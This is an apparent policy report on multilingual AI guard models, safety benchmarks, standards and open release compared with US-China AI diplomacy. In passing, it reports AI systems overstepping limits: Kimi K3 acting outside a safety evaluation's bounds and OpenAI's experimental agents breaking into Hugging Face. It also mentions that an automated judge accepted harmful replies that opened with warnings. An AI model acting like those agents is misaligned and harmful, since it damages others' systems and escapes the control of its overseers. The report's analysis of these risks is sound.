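Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard apply fixed categories, so their low English scores partly reflect rules they were not built to enforce. The drop in scores from English to other languages is more informative, though translation errors may explain some of it, since native speakers checked only small samples in four of the languages. A developer in Lagos or Nairobi should write the policy in English even if the users don't speak it, and should not assume that a bigger guard model is better.

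*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) tested specialised guards on prompts in ten African languages, labelled by native speakers. Nearly half of the guards scored 53 or less at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Llama Guard mostly missed harmful prompts, while many of the others flagged harmless ones. The tests also showed that a chat model can seem safe in Wolof or Oromo only because its replies are gibberish. A developer that counts such replies as refusals will overestimate the model's safety, and the danger will grow as the model gets better at the language.

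#### Thirteen languages to cover a hundred

If a model represents related languages similarly, a developer may be able to train a guard on a few languages and have it work in the rest. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) of the Indian company Repello AI tested this idea. They started with XLM-R, an open model already trained on text in 100 languages. They translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100, averaged the model's activations for each language, and grouped the averages into eight clusters. They then picked one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster, 13 in all, and trained the guard on translations of an Nvidia safety dataset.

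The larger version, with 560 million parameters, averaged 86.3 across six tests in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in eleven languages outside the 13. In a separate experiment, a model trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 on Sindhi, slightly higher than a model trained on Sindhi, which scored 85.6. If this result holds for other clusters, developers could avoid much of the cost of labelling.

These averages make CREST look better than it is, though. Three of the six tests contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. In a fourth, JBB-Behaviors, half the prompts are harmless, and flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.7. The smaller version of CREST, the only one Bansal and Mishra released, scored 66.4 on that test in Hausa and 62.4 in Thai, no better than flagging everything. The non-English tests were also machine-translated. On Cultural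 Kaleidoscope, a collection about local cultural norms, the larger version scored 56.8, compared with 76.6 for DuoGuard, a guard of similar size.

#### The test led by Singapore

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and several other countries tested whether chat models' own safeguards work across languages, without a guard model in front of them. The institutes took about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and translated most of them into nine other languages, producing over 6,000 new prompts. They gave these to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and native speakers judged the replies.

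On average, one model gave acceptable replies 85% of the time and the other 74%. The published results don't identify which is which. Every language came within about 10 to 15 points of English. The gap between models could be larger than the gap between languages. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points on one kind of harm, and at least one handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. In Telugu, one model answered a question about a man in Yokohama with invented facts, then switched to English and discussed where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born.

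A language model also graded the replies, and its grades differed from the human judges' on 15% of the Telugu replies and 19% of the Japanese ones. It often accepted replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. Small developers are the most tempted to rely on an automated judge because they can't pay people to read thousands of transcripts. The exact figures are uncertain, since Vij and colleagues report a single run per language and most languages had few annotators.

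A much cheaper test can detect the same weakness. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) used tools that a student could run on a laptop. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 the same harmful requests in English and five other languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Bengali, and had the smallest Llama Guard 3 model label the replies. It flagged no replies to the 75 English prompts as unsafe, but flagged 35 replies to the 375 prompts in the other languages, or 9%. Llama Guard makes more mistakes outside English, so the 9% is a reason to investigate further, not a reliable estimate of how often the replies were unsafe.

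### Guards built for one region

SEA-Guard covers Burmese, Tagalog, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese and English. Tasawong and colleagues generated its training data around local subjects such as food, festivals and religion. Customs can differ even between neighbouring countries. A bathing ritual opens the Songkran new year in Myanmar but comes at the end in Thailand, so a text that is appropriate in one country may offend people in the other.

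On prompts about local culture in the region's languages, the largest SEA-Guard scored 61.7 out of 100 on a measure that averages performance over all thresholds. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 47.6 and Llama Guard 4 scored 32.4. The 4-billion-parameter SEA-Guard scored 61.2, so a small firm loses little by choosing it. Tasawong and colleagues advise against much smaller models, because they consider guards with about half a billion parameters too unreliable for safety work. Training on ordinary safety data as well improved the guard on general tests but made it worse on local ones.

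Azime and colleagues provide a counterexample to that advice on size. They trained guards of 270 million parameters for ten African languages, and these matched general models up to 30 times their size. Such a guard takes up 0.54 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop. It does only one job, and its base model had already been adapted to African languages.

India provides the best example of what a small group can do. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), working in Pune, built a guard model using two T4s (old, modest GPUs) on Kaggle, a Google service that gives users some free computing time. They compressed the weights of Google's Gemma 3 to four bits each and trained a small set of added weights on Nvidia safety data, which they extended to ten Indian languages with Google Translate. The guard averages about 0.88 on its own test and scores only about 0.01 lower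 in the Indian languages than in English. It also works in six languages it was not trained on, with scores for prompts ranging from 0.75 in Konkani to 0.84 in Nepali.

One of the headline results for IndicGuard is unreliable. Bramhecha and colleagues tested it on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, and report that it flagged none of the harmless prompts and 58.57% of the harmful ones. These percentages are possible only if they counted one prompt as harmless and the other 449 as harmful, which means the guard flagged 263 prompts. Since only 200 are harmful, it must have flagged at least 63 of the harmless ones, about a quarter. A bank or clinic should therefore repeat the test before relying on the guard.

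### Toolkits, shared collections and training

Several programmes try to make safety tools easier to find and use. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit, started at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with support from Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. It offers free software for detecting and reviewing abuse, and it worked with OpenAI on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard. The AI summit in India in February 2026 produced the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. Neither has yet produced much public evidence that small firms in poorer countries use what it offers. A catalogue saves developers search time, but they still have to pay for the GPU and the annotators.

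Singapore's test kit, Project Moonshot, has a clearer record of use. Singapore used it to run the ten-language exercise, and the prompts and scoring methods are public, so Kenya's institute could repeat the Kiswahili part without asking anyone. Gemma 2's 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes, so one large rented GPU would be enough to test it.

Training programmes are harder to judge. China's promise of 5,000 places over five years averages 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, and is too recent to have produced results. Western governments have mostly offered training through joint work, with Kenya as the main African example. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces what each country did in three joint tests. In the ten-language exercise, Kenya's staff annotated and analysed the Kiswahili replies. In a later test of AI agents, they designed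 new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. There is no record that they ran the models in either exercise. There is also no record of Canada, a rich country, running them, so money alone doesn't explain how the partners divided the work.

### Whether these developers can use what they download

Adan and colleagues argue that such help can leave a country dependent, because somebody else decides what to test and for how long. They examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa. Those that borrowed computing power had it only for a limited time, and the team behind the IrokoBench benchmark combined five short-term sources. None of the twelve projects documents a lasting facility with its own computers, permanent staff and funding for several years. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a long mandate but apparently no dedicated computing. Adan and colleagues also cite a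 United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power.

This is good evidence that a free download is not enough, but weaker evidence that these developers can't use open tools at all, because some of the same projects needed few resources. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of GPU time for one of its studies. A South African university team relied on its own hardware, cheap cloud services and volunteers. Another project, using ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries, ran on a single consumer GPU in Barcelona. The hospitals supplied the scans but took no part in the analysis, and Adan and colleagues attribute this to expertise and authority rather than hardware.

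The regional guards support the claim that smaller developers gain most from open tools. Alibaba would probably have built Qwen3Guard without Llama Guard, but the group in Pune relied on Gemma 3 and Nvidia's dataset, neither of which it could have produced itself. The South-East Asian team also built on foreign models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen that AI Singapore had adapted to the region. These published American and Chinese models and data made it possible to build guards for languages that neither country's companies had covered well. Google and a charitable fund supported AfriGuard.

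But the people who have shown this gain are researchers, often with grants or a large company's help. A five-person firm in Kampala that wants to protect a chatbot next month could rent the GPU and install AfriGuard's small model. It would still need someone to write the rules, read a sample of flagged messages in Luganda (which AfriGuard doesn't cover), and decide what to do about them. Paying one local annotator for a year may improve safety at such a firm more than another free guard model would.

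## Open tools as informal standards and as a source of influence

A firm that installs Llama Guard and keeps the default settings also adopts the list of harms that Meta took from MLCommons, perhaps without comparing it with any other. If enough firms do the same, the list becomes an informal standard, though no committee voted on it. The US and Chinese governments both want other countries to build on their technology, partly because adopting the technology can mean adopting its standards too.

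### How a free tool becomes a standard

A tool's defaults matter most to adopters who have no staff to review them. Benchmarks spread because readers want scores they can compare, which is why Alibaba tested Qwen3Guard on English prompts from abroad. Software spreads when other people build on it, because a team that has written its tests for one harness would have to rewrite them to switch. Officials also reuse existing material. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that government experts translated questions from three benchmarks for the ten-language test led by Singapore.

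The pull of a tool depends on how much its users gain from using the same one as everybody else. Suppose a developer uses a tool of quality v that has n other users, and is considering a rival of quality v′ that has m. If each fellow user is worth b to the developer and switching costs s, it will switch when

v′ − v > b(n − m) + s.

For a guard model, b is close to zero, because a guard works just as well if nobody else runs it. Tests have a large b, because a score means little without other models' scores to compare it with. A harness also has a high s. Tests and harnesses should therefore become standards more easily than guards do.

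Publishing a test isn't enough, though. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* followed up three Chinese safety benchmarks, including one from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, and found that their developers had done little with them since launch. (CAICT, which helped to develop another of the three, has since extended its own.)

### The MLCommons hazard list

MLCommons has gone furthest in getting its tests cited in official documents. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42. In late 2025, two parts of the committee's series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, reached the publication stage. MLCommons says both cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing.

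This is the clearest case of an open tool entering the text of a formal standard, but it is modest. A company can follow the standard without using the examples in it. MLCommons also publishes speed tests for AI hardware, and its account doesn't specify which of its benchmarks the two standards cite.

Auditors could do more than committees to spread the hazard list. In February 2026 MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme that is meant to connect test results with standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm back the programme. If auditors begin to ask for an AILuminate grade, companies will find the list hard to avoid, even where no law mentions it. MLCommons cites the precedent of car-safety ratings, where the share of five-star cars in one large market rose from almost nothing to more than 86% over several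 decades.

Unlike car safety ratings, the Chinese-language AI safety scores don't yet show buyers which product earned which grade. MLCommons (2025), working with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the National University of Singapore, released trial scores for Chinese in May 2025. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades without the systems' names because the test is unfinished, so two complete systems that earned "Very Good" appear only as "SUT 15" and "SUT 2". In June 2026 MLCommons offered the benchmark in English and French and still listed Chinese as in development. A company in Shanghai therefore has little reason yet to prefer the benchmark to its own government's list of 31 risks.

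### Inspect

The British government published Inspect in May 2024 with coordination in mind. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, Ian Hogarth, who then chaired the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), said he hoped Inspect would become "a building block for AI Safety Institutes, research organisations, and academia". In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he described open source as a way to coordinate across borders.

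Two years later, UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* cited serious users of Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried Inspect for three months, dropped its own framework and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. Each new test Apollo writes for Inspect makes it harder to switch to another framework. The American evaluator METR has built its cloud platform on Inspect, and other governments use it too, though the institute doesn't name them. More than 240 people have contributed code, and a companion library holds over 200 ready-made tests. UK AISI started the library partly because evaluators lacked shared standards of measurement.

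At least one important Chinese laboratory, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has used Inspect. It ran two tests of AI agents on Inspect for the July 2025 edition of the risk report by Liu and colleagues, using Inspect's built-in agent and limiting each attempt to 75 messages. It ran nine other tests, on subjects such as coding and mathematics, on the Chinese framework OpenCompass, keeping the default settings throughout so that the results would be comparable.

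OpenCompass is a stronger candidate than Inspect for a Chinese standard. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as increasingly like shared scientific infrastructure, with hundreds of benchmarks and better coverage of Chinese than its foreign counterparts. The Shanghai laboratory seems to have chosen Inspect for a job it did especially well, not to replace OpenCompass.

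Britain's standing as a tester also rests on access to models before release, which other countries don't get by downloading Inspect. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, the institute was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Claude Mythos before release.

### Qwen3Guard and the Qwen family

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had put more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, making Qwen the largest model family on the site. If most of them used Qwen3Guard as a filter, the nine categories Alibaba wrote for it would be among the most widely applied definitions of harm in the world.

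But a developer who adapts Qwen doesn't receive Qwen3Guard with it. The guard is a separate download that reads only text, so it can screen a Llama model as easily as a Qwen one, and Llama Guard can screen Qwen. Qwen3Guard would become a true default if the software people use to run Qwen turned it on automatically. We can infer almost nothing about how many services use the guard from the number of Qwen derivatives.

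Alibaba's influence is easier to see among guard developers such as Astroware, which borrowed Qwen3Guard's two-token rule. Alibaba's general-purpose models have spread further. HaloGuard 2.0, CHILLGuard, PolyGuard-Qwen and some versions of SEA-Guard are all retrained Qwen models, but their developers supplied their own safety data, so Alibaba doesn't decide what these guards count as harmful.

### Formal standards

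Formal standard-setting is slower, but it brings rival governments together. SC 42's meeting in Singapore in April 2026 was due to include more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts, Americans and Chinese among them, according to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Singapore used the occasion to propose ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. The proposal builds on Singapore's AI Verify Toolkit and its Starter Kit for testing applications. Singapore trains none of the leading models, yet it may shape how everyone tests them because it had working methods to offer when the committee needed a draft.

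China puts far more people into formal AI standards than into promoting any single tool. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2026), a report by Europe's standards expert in China, counts over 100 Chinese experts registered with SC 42. At home, China planned 344 AI standards by December 2025, 136 of them national and 208 for particular sectors.

In China, borrowing by tools from the standard is better documented than the reverse. CHILLGuard, for example, takes its 31 categories from the standard. Qwen3Guard has its own list of nine, even though the company that made it helped to draft the standard.

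TC260, the committee behind the Chinese list, now asks open-source communities and model providers to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses in its AI Safety Governance Framework (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The paper describing this, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, was written jointly by Concordia AI and Z.ai and shows how foreign ideas can reach a Chinese developer without a treaty. It draws on TC260's work, an ISO/IEC standard for risk assessment and the European Union's code of practice. Its chapter on reducing risk cites a single blog post by the UK AI Security Institute eight times.

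Tse and colleagues also assign guard models the limited role of preventing accidental misuse and giving downstream developers a starting point for their own safety systems. The framework is voluntary, but Z.ai's endorsement matters more than another citation in a research paper would, because Z.ai decides when to release some of the world's most capable open-weight models.

### China's offer to other countries

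On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) interprets WAICO as part of a Chinese bid to set the rules for AI, and reports that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly.

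*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) compares WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up more than a decade ago. The bank offered members finance, whereas WAICO mainly offers access to models. Members can already download these models, so they benefit before any negotiation over terms.

The Chinese law professor Zhang Huibin states the strategic argument most openly. Cheung and Wang report that Zhang expects countries that adopt Chinese open models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules alone. Luong similarly warns that American companies could keep the best models and still lose the power to set technical standards.

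Graylin sees two plausible interpretations of WAICO. It may be a rival institution that creates dependence before the United Nations can agree on anything binding, or it may complement the UN, whose proposed AI fund would also pay for training, data and computing in poorer countries. Graylin thinks the first interpretation is right about Beijing's motives and the second is right about what WAICO will do, and recommends that Western countries take part in WAICO's technical work on evaluation.

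Safety tools are much less prominent than models in this plan, and none of Xi's main promises in Shanghai concerned them. Qwen3Guard would be an obvious addition, but a health ministry that adopts Qwen will have to find it on its own.

### The American offer

The United States has openly stated a similar aim. The news site CyberScoop reported that President Trump's 2025 executive order on AI exports sought to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". Under the resulting American AI Exports Program, groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration, which runs the program, requires each package to include hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The agency had received 78 applications when the first round closed, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application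 Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

The programme's compulsory security layer gives safety tools a clearer place than they have in the Chinese plan. But the layer requires "security and cybersecurity measures", which a consortium could probably provide with access controls and network monitoring, without a guard model or a safety test.

The programme's rules on Chinese suppliers could also exclude some American tools. The law firm Simpson Thacher's summary, *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), explains that Chinese companies may not supply the security layer and that packages must exclude open-weight models those companies developed. HaloGuard 2.0 could be excluded because it is based on Qwen. Another law firm, Pillsbury, notes that an open-weight model can meet the separate ownership test if a qualifying American-controlled company deploys, secures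 and supports it. That might help Astroware meet the ownership test, but it doesn't settle whether a retrained Qwen model still counts as Chinese.

These packages are sold, but American supporters of open weights want to compete more directly with free Chinese downloads. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed a letter backing open-weight AI, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although they sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign.

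Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which comes closest to an American influence strategy built on safety tools. Its members plan to build and share open tools and to use open technology to find and repair software flaws, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety and Security*. Nvidia has a commercial reason for this because it sells chips to people who run open models from any country.

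### Whether adopters stay

Countries that download a model or a tool don't necessarily become loyal to its publisher. Sharma (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that South-East Asia's leading regional models deliberately mix American and Chinese foundations. A ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter has not committed to a supplier. Politics can also override a technical choice. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

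Safety tools are even easier to mix. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used a British harness and a Chinese one in the same study, and Nvidia built a guard model on 23 categories of its own instead of the MLCommons list. Zhang's prediction that rules will follow technology is weak for guard models because an adopter can rewrite the policy, ignore a category or replace the whole guard without changing the main model.

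Sharma nevertheless expects dependence to grow if adopters build up software, retrained models and skilled engineers around one model family. The warning comes from telecommunications, where the US Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks. The approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished six years later. Downloaded files can't be removed in the same way and don't need to be, but Sharma thinks adopters come to depend on the next release. The same applies to guards, because they need regular updates.

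Developers probably stay attached to a test harness longer than to any other safety tool, but its publisher has little power to coerce them. Apollo could keep using and modifying its copy of Inspect if the British government abandoned the project. The institute influences developers by choosing which features to add and which tests to make easy to run, but it can't require the Shanghai AI Laboratory to run any of those tests.

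## Open release compared with diplomacy

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI risks on and off since 2024, but there is still no public sign that their talks have changed how any developer in either country tests or protects a model.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former Biden administration official recalls that China at first wasn't interested in talks, partly because it resented American export controls. It agreed after realising that other countries expected China and the United States to lead and that it had little to lose by talking.

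American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The meeting achieved little by itself. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) treats this agreement as a product of the Geneva talks. It is the clearest commitment the two countries have made on AI. But neither government was likely to hand that decision to a machine, they published no way to verify the promise, and it placed no requirements on AI companies.

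Official talks on AI risk then stopped until 2026. The Trump administration at first dismissed AI safety altogether, according to the same former official. Xi told Trump in autumn 2025 that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI, as AI Safety in China reported, but no talks followed that winter.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted talks between the US and China on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced the new dialogue without naming any topics. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. He expected it to begin within four to eight weeks, but it took about 18. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on September 20, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place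 within that month's trade negotiations.

Xi visited Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' statements on AI, which match almost word for word. The governments promised another exchange by November and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

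The incident channel could eventually change what developers do, because a government can't pass on a warning that its companies never gave it. But seven weeks after the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what a government should do after an alert.

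Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and this time the two sides' accounts differed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives the American account, from a television interview in which Bessent said the leaders agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, which has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The sentence doesn't mention military AI or any agreement.

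Trump told reporters that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, Thorbecke reports. He also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It is also unclear whether officials held the second round of the AI dialogue due that month. The leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

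### Unofficial channels

Experts kept talking when their governments did not, in meetings that diplomats call "Track II". Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites Concordia AI's count of 12 Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. Scientists have also met at larger events, such as this July's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Speakers at a forum there, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese researchers Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan, discussed open weights and AI systems that improve themselves, according to a summary published by AI Safety in China.

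In October 2026 a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, reports that the group also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and that Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia. The American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did the same, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks, neither of which they could have learned from a downloaded test suite.

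Neither OpenAI nor any Chinese company has announced a change of practice as a result of these meetings. The meetings may have had an indirect effect through the risk frameworks that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Z.ai. People who have spent years in these dialogues know foreign safety work well, but they could have read most of it online, so it is hard to tell how much the meetings contributed.

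### The two channels on the same measures

| Measure | Open release | Official talks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to days for a download; months for others to build on it | Two years between Geneva and the agreement to resume, then 18 weeks to the first session |
| Developers reached | Almost any, despite China's firewall and some refusals; nobody has counted the users | Potentially all in both countries; so far none |
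| Depth | Working code, data and weights, but not the strongest private safeguards | Statements of principle and a plan to report incidents |
| Obligation | None | Political promises between governments, without duties for companies |
| Ability to check | Anyone can examine a test or run it on open weights; companies' own filters stay hidden | No published method |
| When relations worsen | Copies keep working; updates and hosted services may stop | Talks often stop, though the leaders still met after new chip curbs in November 2026 |

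Kimmel, a former American diplomat, gives several reasons to doubt that the new dialogue will last. China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. An established channel can also fail when it is needed. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

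On November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The Shenzhen meeting still went ahead three days later, so the AI dialogue has passed one small test. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal could strain the relationship between the US and China. Both could also affect the AI talks, because the talks began as part of the trade negotiations.

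The table leaves out crisis communication, which requires direct contact. If an American company's experimental agents broke into a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials would need to know within hours whether it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, warns that the two countries have no shared understanding of how to respond to such an event and could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A published form could help an official write the warning, but someone in Beijing would still have to receive it and believe it.

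### Whether open release is more reliable

Open release almost always gets a safety tool to developers, which makes it more reliable than diplomacy in that respect. Whether developers use the tool depends mostly on how much they would have to give up. Moonshot could cheaply run the free program Promptfoo on Kimi K2, but publishing a bad test result or delaying a launch would hurt its business. Few Chinese releases came with safety results.

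The kind of risk also matters. Imagine twelve Chinese developers whose models could cause serious harm, each with a 20% chance of adopting a free safeguard. On average, 2.4 of them will adopt it. Now imagine that the two governments have a 10% chance of agreeing to require the safeguard, and that each developer obeys such an agreement with a probability of 90%. The average is then

0.1 × 0.9 × 12 ≈ 1.1.

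By this measure, open release does about twice as well. But the chance that all twelve developers adopt the safeguard is

0.2¹² ≈ 0.000000004 with open release, and 0.1 × 0.9¹² ≈ 0.03 with talks.

These figures are invented, and real developers copy one another, which would raise the first number. But the example shows why people who worry about different harms prefer different channels. For fraud or harassment, each additional protected product reduces the total harm, so the average level of protection matters. If the danger is one downloadable model that helps someone make a pathogen, precautions by eleven developers don't prevent the harm if the twelfth releases such a model.

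Talks have this advantage only if they produce an enforceable duty, and past agreements give little reason to expect one. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama promised that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets with the intent of helping its own companies. Kimmel notes that neither side trusted the other to judge intent and that the promise was short-lived. An agreement to keep "meaningful" human control over AI could fail in the same way. A promise to run a named test and publish the score would be easier to check.

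### Pressure at home

Recent Chinese safety work probably owes more to domestic regulation and commercial pressure than to open release or diplomacy. The timing rules out some diplomatic explanations. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 was already news on September 10, according to AI Safety in China, ten days before the first session of the AI dialogue. Tencent published its Hy4 system card the day after the Shenzhen meeting, but the card runs to 81 pages and includes independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese company according to Thorbecke, so Tencent must have started work on it before the meeting.

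Chinese regulators had been moving in the same direction for months. A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI. By early September 2026, the country's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and biological risks from AI, and the government released a new safety framework later that month. Wang Ruomeng, of China's main economic planning agency, has said that no company, industry or country can solve AI safety alone. A company that expects binding rules has good reason to start testing early. Thorbecke observes that the Communist Party has its own reason to dislike systems that escape control, whatever foreign governments think.

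Chinese developers also face pressure from foreign customers. Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, and the American coding company Cursor has used a version of Moonshot's Kimi. The Trump administration is considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, Maxwell reports, and two Republican lawmakers have opened an investigation. Chinese developers can use safety reports to reassure these customers. Moonshot also had reason to repair its reputation, because its Kimi K3 had recently acted outside the limits of a safety evaluation. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists this among several such incidents. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of the next version.

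This explanation fits the dates well, but the evidence is circumstantial because the companies rarely give their reasons. Researchers could test it by comparing developers that sell mainly in China with those that sell abroad. If both groups began publishing evaluations at the same time, regulation is the more likely cause. If only those selling abroad did, customers probably mattered more.

The other two channels may also have worked through domestic pressure. China issued its new framework in the same month as Xi's visit to Washington, perhaps partly so that Xi would have something to show there. Companies could respond quickly because foreign developers had already published tests and system cards that they could copy.

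The same holds in the United States. According to the German Marshall Fund, the Trump administration set up a pre-release review of new models without any agreement with China. The review is voluntary in name, but companies may find it hard to refuse.

### Ways to combine the two

Open tools could make a diplomatic promise specific, and that promise could give developers a reason to use the tools. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 contain parts of this arrangement, but none sets out the whole of it in detail.

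#### Repairing shared software

Kimmel polled 13 experts on twelve possible topics for official talks, asking them to rate the value and feasibility of each from 1 to 5. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. The former officials thought only two topics had a better than even chance of leading anywhere. One was nuclear risk. The other was using new AI models to find and close flaws in open-source software, which companies and governments in both countries run. (Kimmel recruited the experts mostly through personal connections, so the poll is a guide to informed opinion and no more.)

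The governments could agree that anyone who uses AI to find a flaw in a program will report it to the program's maintainers. The maintainers would then publish the repair as they do now, and every user could install it. The American government could help pay for the repairs, as Brundage and Werner propose. This arrangement would suit open release unusually well, because both countries would benefit from a repair even if diplomacy between them ended.

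The objection is that people who know about a flaw can use it in an attack until someone repairs it. Intelligence agencies in both countries collect unreported flaws, and neither government could tell whether the other had passed on everything it found. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, so American companies would worry about who sees a report before the repair is ready. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles could help but warns that the work itself would need close cooperation.

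#### Agreed tests

Around the time of Trump's visit in May, two Chinese scholars made proposals that would fit open test tools, according to AI Safety in China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation, shared terminology, and exercises in which both countries work through the same imagined emergency. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested exchanging methods for evaluating and red-teaming models.

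Each government could name an institute, and the two institutes could choose a set of tests and publish it in a harness both already know, such as Inspect or OpenCompass. Each would run the tests on its own country's leading models before release and send the other the scores, the settings and perhaps the logs, but never the weights. The ten-language test led by Singapore shows that institutes in different countries can divide up such work, though China was not among the main participants. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the wider dialogue start just as modestly, by building a common understanding before negotiating specific outcomes.

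The United States could check China's test results more easily than China could check American ones. Once Moonshot or Z.ai published a model's weights, American testers could repeat the Chinese tests and catch a false score. Chinese testers couldn't do the same with a closed model from Anthropic or OpenAI, and both companies restrict access from China. The Chinese government might reasonably ask for something in return, such as supervised access to the closed models, which the US government would be reluctant to give.

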